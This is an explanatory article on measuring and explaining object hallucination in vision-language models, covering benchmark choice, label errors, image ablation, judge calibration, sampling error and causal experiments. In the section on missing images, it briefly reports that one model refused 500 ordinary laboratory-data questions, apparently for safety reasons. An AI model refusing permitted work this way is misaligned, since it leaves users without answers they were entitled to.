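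## Choosing a benchmark and checking its scores

Published hallucination rates for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models range from about 10% to 77%. All of them could be correct, because the tests measure different things. An evaluator therefore has to choose a test that fits the question, then check whether its labels, images and grading are good enough to support the score.

### Which test answers which question

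| Question | Kind of test | What the rate is a share of | Rate for Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model invent objects when it describes a picture? | CHAIR and its successors | Objects mentioned, or descriptions written | 9.8% of objects, 51.6% of descriptions (8B version) |
| Does it accept an absent object that a question mentions? | POPE, ORIC, DASH-B | Absent objects in the questions | 10% on POPE (8B version) |
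| Does it give things the wrong name? | WorldVQA | All questions, including declined ones | 76.5% (235B version) |

These rates are shares of different totals, so ranking or averaging them makes no sense. In a description, the model selects which objects to mention, and most of them are easy to see, whereas POPE and WorldVQA include hard cases by design.

A POPE score also doesn't show how often users will get a false yes, because that depends on how often they ask about absent objects. Suppose a model says yes to 10% of questions about absent objects. If half of a user's questions are of this kind, 5% of all the answers will be a false yes. If only one question in twenty is, the figure is 0.5%.

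An app that describes photographs needs the first kind of test, and software that checks whether workers are wearing helmets needs the second. A plant-identification app needs a version of the third that covers only plants.

### Wrong labels

POPE takes its labels from COCO, and some are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

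| Original POPE label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, random setting | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent, popular setting | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent, adversarial setting | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most objects wrongly labelled as present had a lookalike in the picture, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The objects that COCO's annotators missed were hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on how a category is defined, for example whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

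About 5.5% of the labels are wrong, averaged over present and absent objects. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 94.5%, so a model that scores 90% is only about 4.5 points below that.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered yes to 54.0% of the original questions and the larger one to 43.7%. When a label wrongly lists an object as present, yes is scored as correct and no as an error, so the wrong labels had favoured models that often answer yes.

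After the labels were corrected, the number of false yes answers in the random setting nearly doubled for most models. For Ovis2-8B, it rose from 22 to 45, because the old labels had counted some false yes answers as correct. The corrected random set is no longer balanced, with 1,159 present objects and 1,615 absent ones, so an evaluator has to count false yes answers directly instead of calculating them from accuracy and the yes-rate.

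In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assessed the quality of six hallucination benchmarks and judged 16% of the POPE items they sampled to be invalid. In a separate check, Neuhaus and Hein found about 15% to be wrong or ambiguous.

Software is not a safe substitute for human labellers. Guo and colleagues tried two object detectors on the pictures in their test of missing parts. One found only about 70% of the parts in the unedited originals, even when set to accept very weak evidence. The other mistook a different hole for a drain hole the researchers had edited out.

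Papers now differ in which labels they use. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) tests models on POPE questions about three image collections but uses the corrected labels only for COCO, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the original labels.

### Questions that need no picture

A high score isn't evidence that a model used the image unless the questions are hard to answer without it. Image ablation tests this by repeating the questions with the image removed or blanked. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models from 2025, using six benchmarks of academic, medical and video questions. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average.

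Some of that accuracy is luck. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 got 76.0% right with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But each question has four options, and random guessing would get 25%. Subtracting 25 from both scores gives

(47.9 − 25) ÷ (76.0 − 25) = 45%

so slightly less than half of the model's advantage over guessing survived without the images. The same adjustment matters for POPE. A model that scores 88% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 57% of its accuracy but none of its advantage.

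The text of a question can contain clues to the answer that people don't notice. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Even POPE's questions hint at their answers, because objects that are present tend to be common, while randomly chosen absent objects are often rare. In the random setting, a program could score above 50% without any images by answering yes for common objects like "person" and no for rare ones like "giraffe". The popular setting works against this strategy, since its absent objects are common too.

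Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro and changed the models' ranking on two of three benchmarks.

But B-Clean also deletes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), so B-Clean would remove more than half of a benchmark that contained no clues. It would be safer to repeat the test with the options in different orders and delete only the questions that models get right more often than chance.

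An image ablation should use the same prompt as the main test. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so a test with that instruction can underestimate how much a model gets from the text.

### What models do when the picture is missing

Removing the picture also shows whether a model will report that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues put 200 questions, with no image attached, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model described details of the non-existent picture, without expressing uncertainty, more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage.

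Some answers were invented names. Gemini 3 Pro identified a red-shouldered hawk, describing the barring on its chest, and read out a Texas licence plate. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when an image is missing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory data and tested 28 models. On average, the models declined to answer 9.2% of the time because the image was missing. The table shows results for five of them.

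| Model | Correct with image | Correct without image | Declined because image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell further than Gemini 4 Argon's, but much of the difference comes from GPT-6 Astra declining to answer more often. It declined nearly half of the questions and got about 38% of the rest right, compared with 32% for Gemini. Its larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it relies more on the images. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy with images is low partly because it refused 500 questions, apparently for safety reasons, and each refusal counted as wrong.

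The rates from the two studies are also not comparable because the studies defined an admission differently. Han and colleagues' prompt asked for an answer, and they counted a guess as an answer even if it came with a warning that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues counted any sign of uncertainty as an admission.

A model may also decline to answer some kinds of question and not others. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), when Google's Gemma 4 31B had no image, it declined to answer 293 of 300 questions about spatial layout but only 21 of 700 about counting. Three other open models never declined.

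A wrong picture can be a harder test than a missing one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested each question with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. Across ten models, mirage rates on the black and wrong pictures ranged from 45% to 88%. Training the models to decline reduced the rates to 3–18%, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong pictures from the same field.

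The test has to include valid pictures, because otherwise a model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score. Four versions of one model, each from a separate training run, wrongly declined to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of the valid pictures.

Ahmed and colleagues explain mirages by how developers train the models. In ordinary training, every picture matches its question, so the model never learns what to do when one doesn't. Ignoring the picture may also cost the model little. The minimum increase in its training error is

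uncertainty about the answer given the question − uncertainty given the question and picture

If yes and no are equally likely before the model sees the image, and the image settles the answer, the image provides 1 bit of information. If the question's wording already makes yes 95% likely, the image provides only 0.29 bits on average.

In *To See or To Please* (2026), a simple classifier detected blank pictures from the internal activations of each of nine models with at least 99% accuracy. Mirages therefore don't seem to come from a lack of this information inside the model, but the result doesn't show that the models use it when they answer.

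*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) has a useful design for yes-or-no tests. It removes the X-ray or replaces it with random noise or a photograph of a cat. For each version, it reports the accuracy, the yes-rate and the share of originally correct answers that stay the same.

### Contamination

Many developers train their models on COCO's photographs and captions, and CHAIR, POPE and ORIC use pictures from the same collection. A model may score well on these tests partly because it was trained on similar photographs, or on the test pictures themselves.

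Image ablation can't detect this kind of contamination in POPE. The answer to "Is there a chair in the image?" depends on the image, so a model that had memorised the answers would still need the image to recall the right one.

Other evidence of contamination tends to be indirect. When Asadi and colleagues named the benchmark in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two medical and scientific tests. The model had probably learned something about those tests in training, but it may have learned the style of the questions rather than the answers.

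Comparing scores on public and private questions is a stronger check. Han and colleagues kept 67 of their questions private because those questions contain unpublished data. The published counts give the 28 models an average of 36.4% on the private questions and 35.5% on the public ones, so there is no sign that familiar material raised their scores. But the private set is small and may differ in difficulty from the public one.

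An evaluator can do something similar for everyday objects by taking new photographs and writing POPE-style questions about them. If a model does much worse on these than on POPE, contamination is one possible reason. To rule out other reasons, the new photographs need to be about as cluttered as COCO's, and the absent objects in the questions need to be about as misleading as POPE's.

### Selection

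Zhou and colleagues dropped the WorldVQA questions that all five trial models got right and randomly removed some of the remaining easy ones. The final set is 31% easy, 41% medium and 28% hard, where hard questions are those that none of the five models got right.

This kind of filtering can greatly raise a model's wrong-answer rate without changing its answers. Suppose 1,000 ordinary pictures include 400 that every model can name, and one model gets half of the other 600 wrong. Its wrong-answer rate is 30% on the full set and 50% after the evaluator drops the 400 easy pictures.

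Filtering out easy questions helps separate strong models, which would all get them right. But because of this filtering, WorldVQA's rates don't estimate how often a model will misname things in a user's photographs, and neither do DASH-B's. To estimate an everyday rate, an evaluator should sample at random from the pictures users submit and keep the easy ones.

### Checking the judge model

A judge model can agree with people on nearly 95% of answers and still give a misleading rate. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a hallucination. The judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the good answers. It agrees with people on 94.5% of all answers, but the rate it reports is

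0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5%

which is about a third too high. An evaluator who has measured both kinds of error on a sample labelled by people can correct for them:

True rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 10%.

Judges seem to do better when they answer narrow questions. In MMHal and GAVIE, two of the benchmarks that Yan and colleagues assessed, a judge scores how badly an answer hallucinates. The scores correlated with human evaluation at 0.75 and 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. In the researchers' own benchmark, HQH, the judge checks whether the main answer matches the correct one and then counts any other false claims. Its results correlated at 0.96, but HQH also uses different questions, which may explain part of the improvement.

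A model's measured hallucination rate can rise considerably when false claims beyond the main answer are also counted. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32.1% of the HQH questions, but 42.2% of its responses contained either a wrong main answer or a false addition.

Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both models may make the same mistake. Han and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 mark the same answers, and the two agreed on 1,110 of 1,111. Those answers were option letters, numbers or short phrases, which are much easier to mark than a description.

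Human annotators also disagree with each other. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, two annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 cases when the picture was blank, and on 46 of 140, about a third, when it was a wrong picture from the same field. When annotators disagree that often, high agreement between the judge and one of them is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

The explanation that comes with an answer can also affect how a judge marks it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that can see the picture, and repeated some of the tests with a blank image. Nearly every judge was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with the blank image, so they were getting some useful information from the picture. If only the final answer matters, it's safer to remove the explanation before marking.

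### Repeating and rewording the test

A benchmark's scores can be repeatable and still depend heavily on how its questions are worded. Yan and colleagues ran POPE twice on 20 versions of older open models, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9996. When they rewrote the questions in negative form, which reversed the correct answers, the correlation with the original scores fell to 0.36.

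Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 79.1% on the original questions to 50.0% on the negative ones, and its share of yes answers fell from 32.5% to 2.1%. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from trouble understanding negation, so it doesn't prove that the original score was a poor measure of what the model could see. POPE's original scores also correlated with human evaluation at 0.96.

On the two description benchmarks in the study, models' scores on equivalent prompts had correlations of 0.53 and 0.55, mainly because some models wrote much longer descriptions for one prompt than for the other.

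Settings can also change the score. Han and colleagues have two sets of GPT-5.5's answers to their questions, one with 461 correct and one with 477, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. The surviving records don't show which level of reasoning effort produced the lower score.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a score would change somewhat if the evaluator drew a different set of questions. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the 95% interval extends about

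1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

either way. At 88% accuracy on POPE's 3,000 questions, that is 1.2 percentage points.

But POPE has six questions about each picture, so the questions are not independent. A dark or cluttered picture can cause several mistakes. If r is the correlation between mistakes on the same picture, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 5r). With r = 0.2, it grows from 1.2 to 1.6 points. If the six answers for a picture were always all correct or all wrong, there would in effect be only 500 questions, and the margin would be 2.8 points.

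Averaging POPE's three settings adds less information than it seems to, because all three use the same pictures and the same 1,500 questions about objects that are in them. Only the questions about absent objects differ between settings.

Small improvements in a benchmark score may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues tested a method for reducing hallucination on about 9,000 questions per setting, and its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than that of the best earlier method. If the two methods had answered separate sets of 9,000 questions, a difference of less than about 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. Five of the six improvements are smaller than that.

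However, both methods answered the same questions, so the two can be compared more precisely. Only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 360 of these, or 4% of the total, the margin is about 0.4 points. Most of the improvements would then be larger than chance would explain, but the smallest would not. The published table gives only overall scores, so readers can't do this calculation.

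Margins of error are much wider in small tests. In Guo and colleagues' test of missing parts, which used 118 pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has a margin of error of about 8 points, and its lead over Gemini 3 Flash was only six pictures.

### What to report

A report of a hallucination rate should state:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and settings such as reasoning effort and the length limit
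- the full prompt, including whether it allowed the model to decline
- what counts as a hallucination, and what the rate is a share of
- where the labels came from, which version they are, and how many were wrong in a spot check
- how the evaluator chose the pictures and questions, including any filtering by model performance
- the score without images, next to the score expected from guessing
- the share of questions declined, plus the yes-rate for yes-or-no tests, or recall and average length for descriptions
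- how often the judge missed hallucinations and how often it flagged good answers, compared with people
- the number of questions and of separate pictures, with a 95% interval

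## Why models add objects that usually appear together

Some objects often appear together in training pictures, such as forks with plates and keyboards with computer mice. One explanation for object hallucination is that a model learns these combinations and then mentions objects that usually belong in a scene, even when they are absent. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a captioning system that mentioned a fork next to a plate of broccoli, although the picture showed no fork.

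Experiments with edited images support this explanation, but the effect was large in only a few of the models tested. Some invented objects seem to have other causes, such as the model misreading a patch of the image.

### Which objects models invent

Furniture made up 20–50% of the objects that captioning systems hallucinated in 2018, and for nearly every system the most common was a dining table. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before it, since people sit at tables and things sit on top of them. Systems also tended to hallucinate a laptop when the picture contained a cat, and a chair when it contained a dog. Some errors did not fit the scene, however, such as a bed in one system's caption for a picture of a bathroom.

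Li, Du and colleagues put a number on this pattern in 2023. Most of the models they tested had learned to follow instructions from data built on COCO, in which a few kinds of object appear far more often than the rest. The researchers calculated a hit ratio, the share of invented objects that belong to the most frequent ones:

Hit ratio at 10 = average over pictures of (invented objects among the ten most frequent ÷ all invented objects)

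If a model hallucinates four objects in one picture and two in another, and three of the first four but neither of the other two are in the top ten, its hit ratio is the average of 75% and 0%, or about 38%. The researchers also calculated a version of the ratio for pictures that contain a dining table, using the ten objects that most often appear with one.

| Model | Inventions among the ten most frequent objects | Inventions among a dining table's ten most frequent companions |
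|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 56% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42% | 57% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 56% |

These hit ratios should be compared with the share of all object mentions that come from the top ten, because models also mention common objects more often when they are right. If that share is half and every mention is equally likely to be false, the hit ratio will be about 50% without any special tendency to invent common objects. The 12.5% expected if models were equally likely to invent any of the 80 COCO objects is therefore the wrong baseline. Li, Du and colleagues do not give the share of all mentions that come from the top ten, so the hit ratio has no proper baseline. The dining-table version should be compared with how often models invent the same ten objects when there is no table.

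On POPE, InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" 14 percentage points more often for absent objects that usually accompany something in the picture than for absent objects that are merely common. Wrong labels are too rare to explain this gap, so co-occurrence seems to matter in addition to frequency. GPT-5's errors on *ORIC* suggest the same.

### Whether errors follow the picture or the text

A caption can go wrong because the system misreads the picture or because the preceding words suggest a likely continuation. To tell these apart, Rohrbach and colleagues built two simple predictors. One saw only the picture and estimated which objects were in it. The other saw only the words so far and ranked the possible next words, based on COCO captions. They then scored each caption against both:

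- **Image consistency** is the probability that the picture-only predictor gives to the object.
- **Language consistency** is 1 divided by the object's rank in the text-only predictor's list.

For the caption about the plate of broccoli, the text-only predictor ranked "fork" first, "spoon" second and "bowl" third. "Fork" therefore has a language consistency of 1, while "bowl" would have scored 0.33. The picture-only predictor's top guesses were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, so the hallucinated fork fits the text better than the picture.

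The researchers applied these measures to TopDown, one of the better systems of the time, as they removed its parts step by step. The full system invented 7.5% of the objects it mentioned, and the reduced versions invented as many as 18.2%. Errors were closer to the text-only predictor's guesses in versions that invented more objects, and closer to the picture-only predictor's in versions that invented fewer.

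This correlation across five versions of one system doesn't show that language patterns were the original cause. The largest jump, from 9.5% to 17.8%, came when the system lost the features that record where things are in the picture. The system may have used familiar phrases because its visual information was poor.

### Unseen combinations

If models hallucinate objects because they have learned which ones appear together, they should do worse on combinations they have never seen. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by retraining each model on a split of COCO in which object pairs from the training captions do not appear together in the test captions. The table shows the share of captions with a hallucinated object.

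| System | Ordinary test | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Att2In | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| TopDown | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4% | 6.2% |

The rate rose by roughly a third in the first three systems. Neural Baby Talk is the exception because its separate object detector had already trained on pictures from the new test set. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar combinations.

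The rise is good evidence that unfamiliar pictures cause more hallucination, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar combinations of objects are responsible. The two tests use different photographs, which may differ in difficulty. TopDown's rate also rose to 12.1% in another test, where some of the objects were missing from the training data, so either kind of unfamiliarity seems to be enough to increase hallucination.

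### Replacing one object in the picture

A more direct test changes one thing in the picture without changing the model. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to replace objects in COCO photographs with ones that rarely appear in such scenes. In one example, they replaced a person on skis with a bear on skis. After discarding poor edits by hand, they had 1,387 edited versions of 757 photographs.

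They asked about three kinds of object:

- **An object that stayed in the picture**, such as the skis. A model that relies on the person to recognise skis will miss them more often after the edit.
- **An absent object that usually accompanies the one removed**, such as a snowboard. If the person prompted a false yes, the edit should make that answer less common.
- **The new object**, such as the bear.

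The table shows five of the nine models. The error rates come from the published accuracies.

| Model | Remaining object missed, before → after | Absent companion accepted, before → after | New object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0% → 14.4% | 24.8% → 14.6% | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1% → 13.9% | 27.6% → 20.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 24.5% | 9.0% → 7.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1% → 26.2% | 12.6% → 12.3% | 21.4% |
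| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% → 31.8% | 2.4% → 1.9% | 27.3% |

The middle column is the most relevant to object hallucination. Removing a single object eliminated about 40% of Kimi-VL's false yes answers and a quarter of InternVL2.5's. The false-yes rate fell by less than three points for the other seven models, and by about one point or less for five of them, which could be chance. The researchers propose that object hallucination comes mainly from such learned associations. Their results show that the associations matter, but not that they are the main cause in most models.

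The test may also underestimate the effect, because the snow and the skis are still there after the bear replaces the person, and they can also lead the model to add a snowboard.

But the editing itself could produce some of the changes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave unnatural edges or damage nearby objects. If odd-looking pictures make a model answer "no" more often, it will miss more of the remaining objects and accept fewer absent ones, which the explanation also predicts. They confirmed with CLIP that the edited areas resembled the new objects, but this doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. A better control would use the same software to replace the person with another person.

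The last column measures how often a model failed to report an object that was present, although Xu and colleagues call it a hallucination rate. They cite Qwen2.5-VL's high rate as a sign that newer models may be more susceptible to learned associations. But that model also missed 30.0% of the ordinary objects in the unedited photographs, so it tends to answer no in general. Six of the nine models, including GPT-4o, missed the out-of-place object less often than the ordinary ones. InternVL2.5 is the clearest exception, missing 29.3% of the out-of-place objects and 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

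The models also described each picture freely. The published averages imply that about 25% of Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions of the original pictures contained an invented object, compared with 55% for the edited versions. That increase is much larger than any in the yes-or-no results. Part of it may come from the labels, because people wrote COCO's captions for the original photographs, not the edited ones.

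### Covering objects in training pictures

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models with POPEv2, a follow-up to POPE that uses pictures from COCO's training set, which many developers use. They covered one object in each of 500 pictures with a black rectangle and asked the models whether the object was there, both in the covered picture and in the original. They did not train any model on the covered pictures, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of changing the training data.

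| Model | Covered object accepted | Visible object missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 4.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 35.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8% | 5.4% |

LLaVA-1.5 labeled the object as present in half of the pictures where it was not visible. Larger models were not reliably better, and in the Qwen2-VL family they were worse.

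However, the size and position of the black rectangle, which covers between 5% and 25% of the picture, are clues to what lies behind it. A person shown a leash that ends at a dog-sized rectangle might also guess that there is a dog. The researchers could have measured the effect of the rectangle by covering something else and asking about an object that was never there.

LLaVA-1.5 had a better F1 score on COCO pictures outside the training set than on those in it, which suggests that it had learned something too specific to the training pictures. It also invented many objects when describing pictures from its own training data, even though the training captions contained almost none, as measured by CHAIR. So it was not just repeating errors in the captions, at least for the 80 kinds of object that CHAIR covers.

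To find where the errors arise, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect dogs from LLaVA-1.5's internal activations. They tested the probes on 177 pictures with the dog covered. A probe near the end of the model was right for 94.9% of the pictures, while the model's own answers were right for 80.8%. They conclude that the information is available inside the model, and that the bias lies mainly in the output layer, which converts activations into word probabilities.

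This layer also gives higher scores to absent objects that commonly appear with the objects in the picture. When a picture contained a remote control, for example, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than other absent objects.

The probe result is limited because it covers only one kind of object in one model. The correct answer was no for every test picture, so a probe biased towards no would have an advantage. The probe was also trained specifically to detect dogs, so its result shows that a classifier can recover the information, but not that the output layer should have been able to.

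The researchers then retrained only the output layer to make phrases with invented objects less likely. LLaVA-1.5's false-yes rate for covered objects fell from 51.0% to 15.8%, but the share of visible objects it missed rose from 4.6% to 18.0%, so part of the change was a general shift towards answering no. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the false-yes rate fell from 35.8% to 9.6%, but the share of free descriptions with an invented object fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%. Correcting yes-or-no answers may therefore do little to address the causes of invented objects in descriptions.

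### Does the image encoder lose the object?

A competing explanation is that the errors start in the image encoder. If its output does not distinguish a fork from a knife, or a handbag from a fold in a coat, the language model has to guess. The best evidence comes from changing only the encoder. In the comparison by Augustin and colleagues, this change reduced false yes answers to misleading pictures, but the model also missed more objects that were there. Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, found that object hallucination correlates with uncertainty in the encoder's representation of parts of the picture.

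Many vision-language models use CLIP as their encoder, so Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested it by itself in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*. Their test, OHD-Caps, pairs each picture with a correct caption and several altered ones, in which a language model has added or removed objects. CLIP should score the correct caption highest, but it usually didn't, which the researchers took as evidence that the encoder is a source of hallucination.

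But CLIP has two parts, one for pictures and one for text, and either could be at fault. Oh and Hwang (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, kept both parts unchanged and altered only how they scored a caption. Their score is the average of CLIP's score for the full sentence and its scores for each noun:

New score = (sentence score + sum of noun scores) ÷ (number of nouns + 1)

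An invented chair now lowers the average directly, whereas the original score could miss it in a long sentence. The share of correct choices rose from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO pictures and from 12.4% to 46.6% on a second collection. Both scores used the same representation of each picture, so that representation must have contained information that the original score did not use.

The new score still favored the wrong caption for 38% of the COCO pictures. After training on such examples, CLIP chose correctly 84% of the time, which leaves room for a better encoder. But the training changed both CLIP's image and text encoders, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. A better score on OHD-Caps also doesn't guarantee a better vision-language model. Oh and Hwang point to a case where accuracy on POPE fell from 85.4% to 81.2% after the trained CLIP replaced the original.

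*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap between the information in CLIP's output and CLIP's ability to use it. CLIP scored 83.3% when choosing between a present and an absent object from POPE's random setting. LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.3%. LLaVA can't recover information that its encoder has discarded, so CLIP must make some of its mistakes after encoding the picture.

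Oh and Hwang also used their score to select training data. They dropped the 30% of image-caption pairs with the lowest scores, then trained the connector between CLIP and a language model on the rest. The resulting model had an accuracy of 55.5% on POPE, compared with 50.6% for one trained on all the data. Neither model did much better than random guessing, which gets 50%, because the researchers had stopped before instruction tuning due to limited computing resources.

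They also tried dropping other shares of the data:

| Share of data dropped | POPE accuracy | Difference from using all data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.6% | +1.0 |
| 30% | 55.5% | +4.9 |
| 40% | 50.6% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 50.1% | −0.5 |
| 60% | 51.8% | +1.2 |

Only one of the five settings gave a clear improvement, and choosing the best of five tends to exaggerate the effect. When the researchers filtered with CLIP's ordinary score instead, accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 53.1%, which suggests that scores at this stage vary by several points for no obvious reason. This is therefore weak evidence that filtering reduces hallucination. Even a reliable improvement would show that the captions matter without ruling out the encoder as another cause.

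The published paper makes a narrower claim than the 2025 preprint, titled *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*. The published version says that the encoder is "not necessarily a major limiting factor" in detecting hallucinations, and that the study mainly concerns choosing between captions, not writing them.

### Does the language model stop using the image?

The language model may also rely less on the picture as it writes, which would fit the fact that invented objects tend to come late in a description. One invented object can also lead to another. When Rohrbach and colleagues prevented TopDown from naming an absent object, the words that followed changed 47.3% of the time. In one case, an invented dog had led to an invented frisbee.

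Models sometimes mention objects that they can correctly identify as absent when asked directly. The strongest evidence comes from *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, in which LLaVA-1.5 described 500 pictures and then answered a yes-or-no question about whether each object it had mentioned was present. It answered no about 10% of the time, and object detectors usually agreed with that answer. This suggests that the image encoder had kept the information needed to rule out some of the objects the model added.

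The researchers also calculated the probability of each word in a finished caption, both with and without the picture. Many of the probabilities were similar. But this was a single example, and similar probabilities are expected for words such as "of" and "the", or once the earlier text has described the scene.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) contradicts the simplest version of this explanation, that models ignore the image when they invent an object. It measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, gave the image about the same attention when naming invented objects as when naming real ones, in the layers where attention to the image is highest. They gave it less attention when producing other words. However, attention weights alone don't show how much the image influenced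 the word.

Real and invented objects differed in what the models had extracted from the picture. The researchers used the logit lens, which passes a model's internal activations through its output layer to see which words they resemble. In the image regions that received the most attention, the activations usually matched the word the model wrote when the object was real, but not when it was invented.

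The researchers then hid the regions that models had attended to when they invented objects, and asked for new descriptions. One model had reported a handbag while attending to folds in clothing. It stopped mentioning the handbag once the folds were hidden, so this error looks like a visual mistake. A model that had invented a microwave in a kitchen was attending to a region that it represented as a vent. It still mentioned the microwave when that region was hidden, which looks like a learned association. These examples don't show how common each kind of error is, and hiding a region can also change the rest of the description.

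### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations are compatible because learned combinations of objects could cause errors in either the encoder or the language model. An encoder such as CLIP also learned from pictures and captions, so its representation of a plate could itself suggest a fork. Tracing an error to the encoder would therefore not rule out co-occurrence as its cause.

To test whether the encoder lost an object, researchers need to train a probe to detect it from the encoder's output. The dog experiment does this for one kind of object, and only when it covers at least 5% of the picture. Its result is weak evidence about forks, small print or background objects, which an encoder is more likely to lose.

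Researchers can test the influence of earlier text by removing it and keeping the picture the same. LLaVA-1.5 has answered "no" when asked directly whether objects it had mentioned were present, which shows that earlier text influences its output. Direct questions cannot isolate the effect of co-occurrence, though, because the rest of the picture can still suggest the missing object.

The decisive test of whether models add objects because they learned them together would change only how often those objects appear together in the training data. Researchers could train two copies of a model on sets with equal numbers of forks and plates, which appear together in one set and separately in the other. Both copies would then describe the same photographs of plates without forks. If the copy trained on forks and plates together added more forks, the combination would have to be the cause, since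 everything else was equal. None of the experiments described here does this, though the unseen-combination test comes closest. It changed the test photographs as well as the training data.

Fine-tuning a model on examples like those in *ORIC*, with objects in unexpected places, made it better at recognising such objects, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of test data. This is some evidence for the co-occurrence explanation, but practice on difficult pictures could also have improved the model's recognition in general.

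## How gaps in training data lead to invented names

Learning which objects appear together can explain why a model reports a fork that isn't on the plate, but not why it calls Mukden Palace the Forbidden City. To make that second error, the model must lack the right name and give a name anyway, instead of answering "a Chinese palace" or "I don't know". A gap in the training data explains the missing name but not the guess. On WorldVQA, GPT-5.1 declined three times as many questions as GPT-5.2, though the two were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted.

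Good evidence shows that models are worse at recognising rare things. The evidence on why they guess is weaker, and much of it comes from text-only language models.

### Rare things are harder to recognise

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five collections of image-text pairs, the largest with about 400 million pairs. The concepts came from 27 existing tests and include bird species, car models, flowers and dishes. Searching the captions is not enough to count them, because a caption often leaves out what the picture shows. The researchers therefore used three steps:

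1. Search the captions for the concept's words.
2. Run an image-tagging model over the pictures to find those that show the concept.
3. Count only the pairs that turn up in both searches.

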